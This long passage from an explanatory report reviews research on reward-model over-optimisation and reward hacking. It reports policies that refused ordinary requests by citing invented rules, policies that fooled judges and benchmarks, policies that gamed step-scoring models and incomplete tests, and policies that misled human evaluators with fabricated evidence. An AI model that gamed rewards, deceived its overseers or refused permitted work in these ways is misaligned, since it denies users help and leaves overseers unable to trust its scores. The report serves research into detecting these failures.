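Most of these experiments copy a design from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure over-optimisation, which begins when further gains in a judge's score start to lower real quality. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters:

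1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the 6B model, the gold standard, marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. They optimised a 1.2B policy against each of the smaller models, by best-of-N sampling or by PPO.
4. Throughout, they scored the policy's answers with both the small model and the gold standard.

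They measured optimisation pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root behaves like a distance. If the original policy has a quality of 0, the gold-standard score followed these curves:

R(d) = d(a − b d) for best-of-N sampling

R(d) = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

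The coefficient a sets how fast quality rises at first, b sets how strongly the judge's errors pull it back down, and both depend on the judge.

If a is 1 and b is 0.1 in the best-of-N curve, true quality is 0.9 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2, and it peaks at 2.5 at d = 5. It then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to 0 at d = 10, where the policy is no better than it was at d = 0. The small model's score keeps rising throughout. A developer who validates the judge only up to d = 2 sees true quality improve at every check and gets no warning of the decline beyond d = 5.

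Someone who already knows the formula could estimate b from the early data. Quality per unit of distance falls from 0.9 at d = 1 to 0.8 at d = 2, and the difference is b. But if each of the two quality measurements has a standard error of 0.1, the estimate of b is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.11, which is compatible with no decline.

Gao and colleagues showed that extrapolation can work when measurements are easy to obtain. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held in an experiment up to N = 60,000, which raised d from about 2.4 to about 3.2. This is the best evidence that over-optimisation can be forecast, though the forecast covered a modest distance and relied on a gold standard they could consult as often as they liked.

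A company that only picks the best of several drafts may never reach the peak. With the coefficients above, reaching d = 5 by best-of-N sampling would take about 200 billion drafts per question. Reinforcement learning goes much further, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Its peak, at d = e^(a/b − 1), is also harder to predict. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3. The reinforcement-learning formula fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

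Random noise in the judge cannot explain the fall, because in the simple model described earlier, noise shrinks the real gain but never reverses it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the judge's training data. For those outputs, the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

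In Gao's experiments, a 6B policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2B one, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold standard's was almost the same. This is encouraging for using a judge on stronger policies. If the pattern held generally, a judge's safe range would depend on how hard one optimises and hardly at all on the policy's size. But Gao compared only two sizes, and people could easily have assessed either model's answers.

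### How far a given amount of data allows one to go

Gao's group found that judges trained on more comparisons over-optimise less, but could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Suppose the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. People have compared M pairs of answers, a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the developer lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K. Then the real gain over the starting policy is at most

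σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms come from separate limits. A policy that stays within K of its starting point can shift only a limited amount of probability towards better answers, which caps the gain at σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. Even someone who knew which of the relevant answers was best could gain only about as much as the best of 2pM random draws, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

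The useful amount of optimisation grows very slowly with data. If one answer in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by about 14%. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the optimisation budget K at roughly ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

They tested the square-root-of-logarithm form with a 70B reward model as the gold standard. They trained judges of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on up to 300,000 pairs of answers that it had labelled. The form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results and beat the alternatives they tried. It also held when they added random noise to the labels.

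Random noise is easier to handle than consistent error, however. The theory assumes that each label is more likely to favour the better answer than the worse one. Engineers who consistently prefer plausible but wrong network advice break that assumption, and more labels from them would not help. The bound also limits how much a well-chosen policy can gain, but not how much a policy can lose by being optimised too far.

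### Over-optimisation without a reward model, or without much distance

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and related methods, which don't need one. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in quality more firmly than they support Gao's exact formula. The nine policies that Frick's group trained with DPO could therefore have gone past their peak too.

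Distance is also a poor guide to risk when comparing different methods. Gao's group found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement, and warned against using KL divergence to compare them. Wahi (2026) argues more generally in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a policy can safely move a long way in directions where the judge is accurate, while a small change is enough to exploit an error close to the starting policy. An imperfect judge also does not always produce a rise followed by a fall. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm.

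In Wahi's practical example, an automated process repeatedly revised a model's instructions without training the model. One revision raised the share of the model's explanations that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. With the revised instructions, the model used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects, the actual task, had not changed. A support company that rewrites its prompts until the judge passes the outputs is running the same kind of optimisation, even if it never changes the model's weights.

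### Reasoning judges, and a deception that two other judges missed

The judges in Gao's experiments output a score directly. Many newer judges write out their reasoning first, and they do better on benchmarks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) used Gao's design with more recent models to test whether these judges' scores also make better training rewards.

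The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that scored answers from 0 to 9 after long reasoning. The judges were based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and trained on its scores for about 164,000 examples. The judges without reasoning, from 1.7B to 14B parameters, learned only to predict the score. The reasoning judges, from 1.7B to 8B, first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and were then trained by reinforcement learning to match its scores.

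The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold standard on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 for perfect agreement. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies against the judges. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and shifts the policy towards those that score above the average for that prompt. They trained for up to 1,200 steps and used the gold standard to score the policies on 1,000 new prompts during training.

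| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score of the policies as training went on |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guidelines | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 85.1 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold standard's reasoning | 86.0 | Collapsed |

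A judge's agreement score did not predict how training turned out. Training collapsed with a judge that scored 89.7 but not with one that scored 85.9, and two 4B judges less than a point apart led to opposite results. Every judge without reasoning, whatever its size, led to reward hacking, with the policies getting close to the maximum of 9 from their own judge but lower scores on the gold standard.

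Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly, according to both the judges and the gold standard. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the scores had jumped because the policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests by citing an invented rule, and to add text that persuaded the judge the refusal was correct. The strategy was consistent across the 100 outputs they inspected from one of these policies, a version of Llama-3.1-8B.

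The judges already had instructions to give very poor marks to any answer crafted to win a high score. After finding the deception, the group rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to target it, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The deception also fooled a judge from outside the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The benchmark uses different prompts, and its judge compares each of a policy's answers with one from a fixed baseline instead of scoring it singly. In creative writing, the deceptive Llama policy won 89.6% of the comparisons, which put it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A 70B Llama model fine-tuned by Nvidia won 36.4%.

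The 4B reasoning judge therefore passed downstream validation twice, since its policies did better on both the gold standard and a separate benchmark with a separate judge. But language models gave both verdicts, and the policy had found a weakness that those models share. The same caution applies to the studies by Gao, Aouad and Wen and their colleagues, which also use a model's score to measure true quality. Their curves show when a policy starts to exploit errors only if the gold standard detects those errors. Otherwise, the curves would show continued improvement.

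Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to be effective. Their results do not rule out a less flattering explanation. A judge that learns to imitate the gold standard's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so a policy that fools the judge also fools the gold standard. Judges that never saw the reasoning have different weaknesses, and the gold standard can detect when a policy exploits them. If so, the policies in both the "collapsed" and "kept rising" rows were hacking, and the table mostly shows whether the gold standard detected it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had no part in the judges' training.

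### If people had been unable to see the deception

These policies were exposed because anyone can see that refusing to write a short essay about good habits is a bad answer. If the policy instead wrote the kind of network advice that no engineer at the support company can trace, with a false but convincing account of why it works, the engineers would read the outputs and find nothing wrong. The scores from the training judge, a much larger judge, and a benchmark run with another company's model would also agree, and the engineers would probably release the policy.

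Some warning signs were visible without understanding the answers. An 8B model could not plausibly write better than Gemini 2.5. The policy also improved suddenly after hundreds of steps of slow progress, and its performance was uneven, with a win rate of only 39.1% on Arena-Hard's harder technical prompts. But these signs would be weak evidence against a superhuman policy. Developers expect a new frontier model to beat every older one, so a top score would not look suspicious, and real capabilities can also improve suddenly. Unevenness was not a reliable sign in these experiments either. Against an 8B judge that compared pairs of answers, another Llama policy learned a similar deception and won 90.8% of comparisons in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, where o3 won 86.8%.

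Return rates would still have exposed policies like Liu's, because customers whose requests the model refuses would come back within the week.

Liu's group stresses that an 8B policy, given enough training steps, found exploits in two much stronger judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Keeping the judge stronger than the policy therefore does not prevent such exploits. People offered protection here because they could recognise a bad answer when they read one.

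### Judges that score each step of a solution

One response to the weakness of overall scores is to score each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. Process reward models do this, and developers use them to train models on mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran increasingly adversarial tests on three open process reward models, two from the Skywork family (1.5B and 7B) and one from Qwen (7B).

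The first test used edited versions of existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution without changing its logic moved the scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the desired result. Inserting a false assumption lowered the scores from the Qwen model by 0.78 on average, but those from the 7B Skywork model by only 0.15. Removing the question lowered the Qwen model's scores by only 0.07.

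They then searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On the smaller Skywork model, the strings raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 and worked nearly as well on problems outside the search. The Qwen model's scores for flawed solutions went down instead.

Finally, the group trained a 1.5B policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only reward. Against the smaller Skywork model, the policy's average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. Against Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy wrote only a sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no error for the Qwen model to detect.

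The judge that had withstood the direct attack failed worst in training. The string search could only add text to an existing solution, which could not hide a bad step because the Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, but in training the policy could remove the steps.

To see what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, the group had its solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the untrained policy scored 0.246 and the trained policy scored 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. Style therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Given the accuracy figures, little of the rest can have come from correct mathematics.

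This experiment is harsher than most real training. A 1.5B model can solve almost no AIME problems, so exploiting the judge was nearly the only way it could raise its score. A more capable policy might get better at the task for a while first, as the policies in Gao's experiments did. The failure was also easy to see from the accuracy, because each AIME problem has a known answer.

### Warning signs that training can erase

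When researchers can't measure the criterion, looking for some other sign of hacking can go wrong, as a study of legal reasoning shows. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length. This fixed formula is much cruder than an AI judge, but it stands in for one that rewards the look of legal writing instead of its substance. They tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a set of legal tasks.

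Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% because the model had mostly stopped giving an answer. It answered in the required form 90.0% of the time before training and 10.9% after. It was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, but that sample is too small to show whether it had kept its legal ability.

The researchers had also designed a score to detect this problem by measuring how lawyerly an answer looked, regardless of whether it was correct. But the score depended on the same features as the reward, mainly length. It averaged 0.84 before training and 0.98 after, with almost no variation between answers, so it could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A separate check on whether citations had a plausible form did not help either. All 12 case names the researchers extracted from the trained model's answers passed, including one that appeared five times and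 that they suspect the model had memorised. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must not share features with the reward it monitors.

The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for this result. The model could write at most 256 tokens, the reward favored answers longer than that, and the instructions put the yes or no at the end. Many answers may have been cut off before reaching it. That would still be a consequence of the reward, but a less interesting one than learning to avoid commitment. The result also comes from a single training run.

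Their early checkpoints are an exception to Gao's curve. Accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, in a run of 476 steps. These figures are noisy with so few questions, but they show no initial rise. A company that validated this reward on lightly trained policies might have noticed the harm.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on programming problems, using as the reward an incomplete set of tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. They judged the results with a fuller set of tests that the models never trained on. The average pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. On the full tests it peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. Someone who checked at step 100 would have seen both pass rates rising and extended the training.

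Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier warning by questioning the policy itself. At each checkpoint they showed it a fixed set of candidate programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. The policy became better at answering all three questions before it began hacking often. High scores at a checkpoint tended to be followed by heavy hacking, even when the policy was hacking little at the time.

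This is promising because nobody has to assess the policy's work during training. But two language models marked the policy's explanations, with people checking a sample, so the warning system also relies on AI judges. The policies it worked on also had no reason to hide what they knew. When the group switched the reward to the full tests, visible hacking fell, but the models could still explain the flaws, and hacking returned quickly when the flawed tests were restored. A model's good behaviour under a sound reward was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave under a flawed one.

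### Checking with a judge and training on it

These results follow from a change in what a judge's verdict means. Suppose half of the support company's training runs produce a better model and half a worse one, and its judge passes 95% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones. After a pass, the company's confidence that a run produced a better model should rise from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

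Now the company trains its model on the judge's score. The good runs still pass 95% of the time, but the bad runs have also learned to please the judge, and they pass more often:

| Share of bad runs that pass | Confidence that a run is good after it passes |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 50% |

In the bottom row, a pass gives the company no evidence about whether a run is good or bad. If deception scored higher than honest work, as it did for Liu's policies, bad runs could pass more often than good ones, and a pass would be evidence against the run. Here, training causes an extreme form of the drop in specificity from the earlier statistical example.

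The 20% figure came from validating the judge on runs that had not trained on it. It is correct for those runs, but the company would be wrong to apply it to runs that trained on the judge. To get a figure for these, the company would have to measure the criterion on runs that had trained on the judge to the same degree and by the same method as the ones it wants to assess.

Using the judge only as a check is safer than training against it. If the company discards a failed run and starts an independent one, its confidence in the first run that passes is still 83%, however many attempts that takes. But if its staff look at why the run failed and adjust the next one to satisfy the judge, they are optimising against it by hand. Wahi's revised instructions show how far this can go.

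### What researchers have tried

In Liu's experiments, larger judges without reasoning delayed reward hacking and led to a higher peak in quality, but the policy eventually hacked judges of every size from 1.7B to 14B. Gao's group likewise found that b, the coefficient that pulls quality down, changes smoothly with the judge's size, so a larger judge allows more optimisation before quality peaks. They also found no size at which the problem disappeared.

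**Penalties for drifting from the starting policy.** Developers often subtract from the reward a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty, like stopping early, changed how far the policy moved but not its real quality at any given distance, although they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14B judge, and all the policies still hacked the judge. Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop, which requires measuring the criterion.

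Liu's group had the gold standard write specific scoring guidelines, or rubrics, for each prompt and gave them to the 14B judge. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for a judge without special training and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the trained judge, but the policies still hacked the trained judge.

**Longer reasoning.** The group also trained 8B judges that reasoned for an average of about 43 tokens, 200 tokens or 980 tokens. Policies trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning hacked the most, and those trained against the judge with the longest reasoning received the best scores from the gold standard. Those scores are hard to count as a success, since the policies that scored highest had learned to deceive the gold standard.

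**Judges kept out of training.** A second judge that the policy never trains on is the cheapest independent check. In Liu's experiments, the gold-standard judge exposed hacking against every judge without reasoning and against the reasoning judges that had not been trained to imitate it. It missed the most important deception, as did GPT-4.1, which differed from the training judge in developer, task and prompts. A held-out judge catches exploits that are specific to the training judge, and nobody has a good way to tell in advance which exploits those will be.

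Liu's and Tiwari's groups both recommend trying several judges at once, and Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups of judges, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced over-optimisation. Averaging the scores of Liu's training judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 would not have exposed the deceptive policy, because all three rated it highly. Training against all three from the start might have made the deception harder for the policy to discover, but Liu's group did not test this.

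**Rewards that include the criterion.** Sahoo and Shenk propose adding a term for correct answers to their legal reward. They calculate that it would need a weight of at least 2, because without it a plain correct answer earns about 2 points less than a long, lawyerly non-answer. They did not test this. The proposal assumes that the developer knows the correct answers, in which case the reward depends less on the judge.

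**Attacking the judge on purpose.** Tiwari and colleagues recommend that developers try to break a judge by training a policy against it before they rely on it. This tests the judge under the pressure it will face, which no set of fixed examples does, and their Qwen result shows that fixed examples and direct attacks can both miss a fatal weakness. To recognise a break, though, the developer needs a criterion that the policy cannot also fool, such as known answers to mathematics problems. The support company could use return rates, but it would have to wait a week for each attempt, and some customers would get bad advice. If nobody can assess the advice and its effects take years to appear, the policy would end with a high score and the developer could not tell whether it had broken the judge.

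## Experiments in which the policy is stronger than its evaluators

A judge can fail even when no policy has trained against it, because a policy can become too good for it to assess. Nobody can measure this directly on a superhuman policy, since that would take someone who knows when the judge is wrong. Researchers instead test evaluators in fields where the correct answers are known, such as competition mathematics. An evaluator without access to the answers assesses a policy that is stronger than the evaluator, or stronger than the models the evaluator learned from. The researchers then check its judgments against the answers to see whether its error rate rises as the policy improves.

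The support company could run such an experiment on old complaints whose causes its engineers have already traced. Trainees who have not read the engineers' findings would grade replies from an early version of the model and from a later, better one. If the trainees made more mistakes grading the later version, the company would have some idea of how well its engineers might grade a version more capable than they are.

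Research on debate, assisted reviewers and weak-to-strong generalisation uses the same design to test ways of helping the weaker side. The evaluators in the experiments below get no such help.

### How long a fine-tuned judge lasts

Many developers fine-tune a small model to act as a judge, because it can match a larger general-purpose model at lower cost. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, asked how well such a judge copes when the models it assesses get better:

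1. They took about 40,000 Olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers and had nine open models write 20 solutions to each.
2. They sorted the models by how often a solution was right. Four older or smaller models scored between 17% and 26%, and five newer or larger ones between 42% and 50%, with none in between.
3. They paired a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. Both came from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising one model's style.
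4. They trained judges to pick the correct solution, using 70,000 pairs either from the weak models or from the strong ones.
5. They tested every judge on new problems, with pairs from both groups. Each pair appeared in both orders, because judges tend to favour one position.

They built the judges on three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Small-24B) and trained each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the judge to imitate correct written verdicts, and DPO taught it to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones. The third method combined the two.

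Two measures summarise the results. FutureProof takes a judge trained on weak models and subtracts its accuracy on weak models' solutions from its accuracy on strong models' solutions. A negative value means that the judge gets worse as the models improve. RefreshAdvantage compares two judges on strong models' solutions, and is the accuracy of the one trained on strong models minus that of the one trained on weak models. It shows how much retraining helps. These invented figures illustrate both:

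| Judge | Accuracy on weak models' solutions | Accuracy on strong models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak models | 60% | 55% |
| Trained on strong models | 61% | 62% |

Here FutureProof is 55 − 60 = −5 points, and RefreshAdvantage is 62 − 55 = 7 points.

FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of base model and training recipe. Neither a larger judge nor any particular recipe reliably reduced the loss. RefreshAdvantage was positive for all nine. Retraining helped least under supervised fine-tuning and most under DPO, where it added 4.3 points for Ministral-8B and 7.6 for Mistral-Small-24B. Results on a second dataset, of multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics, were broadly similar.

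A judge might lose accuracy on stronger models because their mistakes are subtler and so harder for any judge to find, or because it learned the typical mistakes of older models, which newer ones no longer make. Singh and colleagues also tested judges trained on strong models on weak models' solutions, and the results favour the second explanation. With DPO, a judge trained on strong models was more accurate on weak models' solutions than a judge trained on those weak models, and it was more accurate still on strong models' solutions. The retrained judge therefore did better on the new solutions than the old judge had done on the old ones, as in the invented table, so the strong models' solutions were not inherently harder for these judges to assess.

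The results for the base models support the same conclusion. Mistral-Small-24B is one of the five strong models, yet judges built on it still got worse on strong solutions if they had trained only on weak ones, so being able to solve the problems did not prevent this. The other two base models belong to the weak group, and training on correctly labelled solutions helped them to judge models about twice as good as themselves. That is encouraging for using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, provided that the labels are correct.

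Developers may not need to train a new judge from scratch for each generation of models. Singh's group also took judges trained on weak models' solutions and trained them further on strong models' solutions, using only DPO. For two of the three base models, these judges did almost as well on strong models' solutions as judges trained from scratch.

Nearly every judge was also less accurate on problems absent from its training than on familiar problems with new solutions, even when the same models had written the solutions. If the support company launches a new product, its judge may become less accurate before the model improves at all.

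The study measures how accurately a judge picks the better of two solutions. It did not train a policy on the judges' scores, so it does not show how much a loss of five or seven points matters for training. The earlier studies of reward models found that accuracy predicts training results only loosely. The experiments on over-optimisation suggest that a policy training against an out-of-date judge would do worse than these off-the-shelf models did, because training would push it towards solutions that the judge wrongly scores highly.

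### Retraining depends on an answer key

Retraining the judges solved most of the problem in Singh's experiment, but it relied on the answer key twice. The researchers used the key to identify the correct solution in each pair and to sort GPT-4o's written verdicts into examples for the judges to follow or avoid.

For a superhuman policy, no such key would exist. Labels from the support company's engineers or from the old judge would carry the labelers' mistakes into the new judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that automatic scoring does not end the need for supervision, because each new task needs a new target to score against. Such targets are expensive in expert fields, and open-ended tasks may have several valid answers.

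Answer keys also become less useful as a policy improves. To make a training pair, a model has to get the same question right at least once and wrong at least once in 20 attempts. Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest of the nine models, did so on only 47% of the mathematics problems and 34% of the multiple-choice questions, mostly because it got the easier ones right every time. Mid-range models did so on up to 65% of the mathematics problems. A policy that solved nearly everything would produce usable pairs only from questions at the limit of its ability, where known answers are scarcest.

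Singh's experiment has only two levels of ability, so it cannot show what happens to a judge that goes several model generations without retraining. The judge might keep losing accuracy with each generation, or its accuracy might level off once it has lost whatever was specific to the old models. The difference matters to a company that no longer has reliable labels for retraining its judge.

### Judges trained on easy problems and used on hard ones

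If nobody can label the hard cases, a developer might train the judge on easy ones and hope that its skill carries over. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this with mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a model that learned to check solutions to easy problems might be able to check solutions to harder problems that it could not solve.

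"Easy-to-Hard Generalization" (Sun et al., 2024) used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The researchers trained both a policy and an evaluator on the solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, and kept only the questions from levels 4 and 5. Their best evaluators scored each step of a solution as well as its final answer. On the hard problems, they used these evaluators either to choose among many sampled solutions or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. All the models were versions of Llemma, an open mathematics model, with 7 billion or 34 billion parameters.

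The evaluators helped, especially on the hard problems. The 34B model solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test when an evaluator trained on easy problems ranked 1,024 sampled solutions to each problem. Without an evaluator, 34B models trained on easy problems solved 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on their training data, when they gave the most common of 256 answers. A 7B model trained by reinforcement learning against such an evaluator reached 34.0%, while 7B models with only supervised training on easy problems reached 19.8% or 30.0% with a single answer. In some comparisons, training with human supervision on only the easy problems beat training on all five difficulty levels with a reward for the correct final answer.

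These totals cover the whole test, and about 45% of MATH problems are easy ones, in levels 1 to 3. Sun and colleagues plotted the hard problems separately and found a marked improvement there too, so the result does not depend on the easy ones.

Sun's result does not contradict Singh's, because the two groups compared different things. Singh and colleagues compared a judge with its own earlier performance, while Sun and colleagues compared having an evaluator with having none. Suppose a judge picks the correct one of two solutions 75% of the time on easy problems and 62% of the time on hard ones. By Singh's measure it has lost 13 points, but by Sun's it is still useful, because choosing at random would be right half the time. Sun's group preferred to measure the policy's final performance rather than the evaluator's accuracy on individual steps, so their work is closer to downstream validation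 than Singh's.

Sun's experiment is therefore encouraging for a developer who needs some improvement on hard problems, but it gives little evidence of how reliable the judge is on them, because an evaluator can raise a policy's score while still approving many wrong solutions. The experiment also varied the problems' difficulty much more than their type. A level 5 problem takes more steps than a level 2 problem, and often a cleverer idea, but many of the steps are ordinary algebra that an evaluator has already learned to check. Network advice based on an unfamiliar interaction between settings may not break down into familiar steps.

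Reward models had done worse in an earlier, broader test. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models under one set of conditions and tested them under another, across 69 such shifts. By default, the reward models did not learn to score how well an answer followed instructions, and tended to favour answers that resembled ordinary internet text. Methods that used the models' internal representations generalised better than standard fine-tuning, but they also often failed. This suggests that Sun's success was partly due to testing on mathematics, where a step's correctness doesn't depend on its style.

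*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) compared how well judges evaluated pairs of answers to easy questions, taken from school and college subjects, and hard ones from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. It concluded that the best judges of the time struggled with the hard pairs. But a 7.8B model wrote the easy answers and GPT-4o wrote the hard ones, so the comparison can't show whether the judges struggled because the questions were harder, because the policy was stronger, or both. In practice, difficulty and policy strength would often increase together, since people give better models harder work.

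*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that training on easy tasks will be enough for research tasks without clear right answers. Models trained largely on checkable tasks also write well, and people who expect the approach to work often cite this as evidence. The paper argues that because people can give a reliable training signal for writing, good writing is no evidence about tasks where their feedback is unreliable. This objection applies only partly to Sun's experiment, since that evaluator improved results on hard problems it had no labels for. But the researchers could confirm the improvement only because they had the answers to those problems.

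### When the evaluators are people

People's verdicts are a poor criterion if training makes a policy better at convincing people when it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training does this. (This is a different Wen from the one who compared ten reward models.)

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The starting policies were a 7B Llama 2 model and a 7B coding model, each fine-tuned on its task, and the researchers trained them further with PPO.

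For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. This imitated their evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote two or three simple tests and ran them.

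Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they accepted, counting only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

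| Task and reward | False positive rate | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The policies' real accuracy barely improved. The paper's headline figures for false positives, 24.1% and 18.3%, are percentage-point increases, taken from the first and third rows. In the first row, the readers ended up wrong more than half the time.

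People's specificity on the first task fell from 59% to 35%. In the statistical examples, a fall of only 5 points was enough to make a small loss look like a gain. In these experiments, a company would have seen approval rise in all three cases and concluded that its reward was working.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the policies misled them. After training, the reading policy invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept to one line of argument, whereas the untrained policy had sometimes contradicted itself. The programming policy wrote denser, harder-to-read code with fewer helper functions, and its wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests more often. Evaluators used their full time on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors.

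As a control, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained policies on the true answers instead. Accuracy improved, and false positives rose much less. The persuasion therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The researchers call it unintended sophistry because they had not designed the reward to produce deception.

### What a re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, also appeared at ICLR 2026 and deals mainly with the reading task.

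During training, the code cut off each story after a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86–88% did not. The policy therefore usually could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Chandna's group first became suspicious when their copies of the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

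They reran the version with the general reward model. Under roughly the original conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, training on the reward model raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72% as the reward went up.

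Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but their third run does not quite support that. It kept the new model and the other changes but again shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it did not fall while the reward rose, so the hacking did not return. Something else among the changes, perhaps the newer model or the reasoning, was enough to remove it. It is safer to conclude that the original result was fragile, and that missing information explains why the policy could not learn the task.

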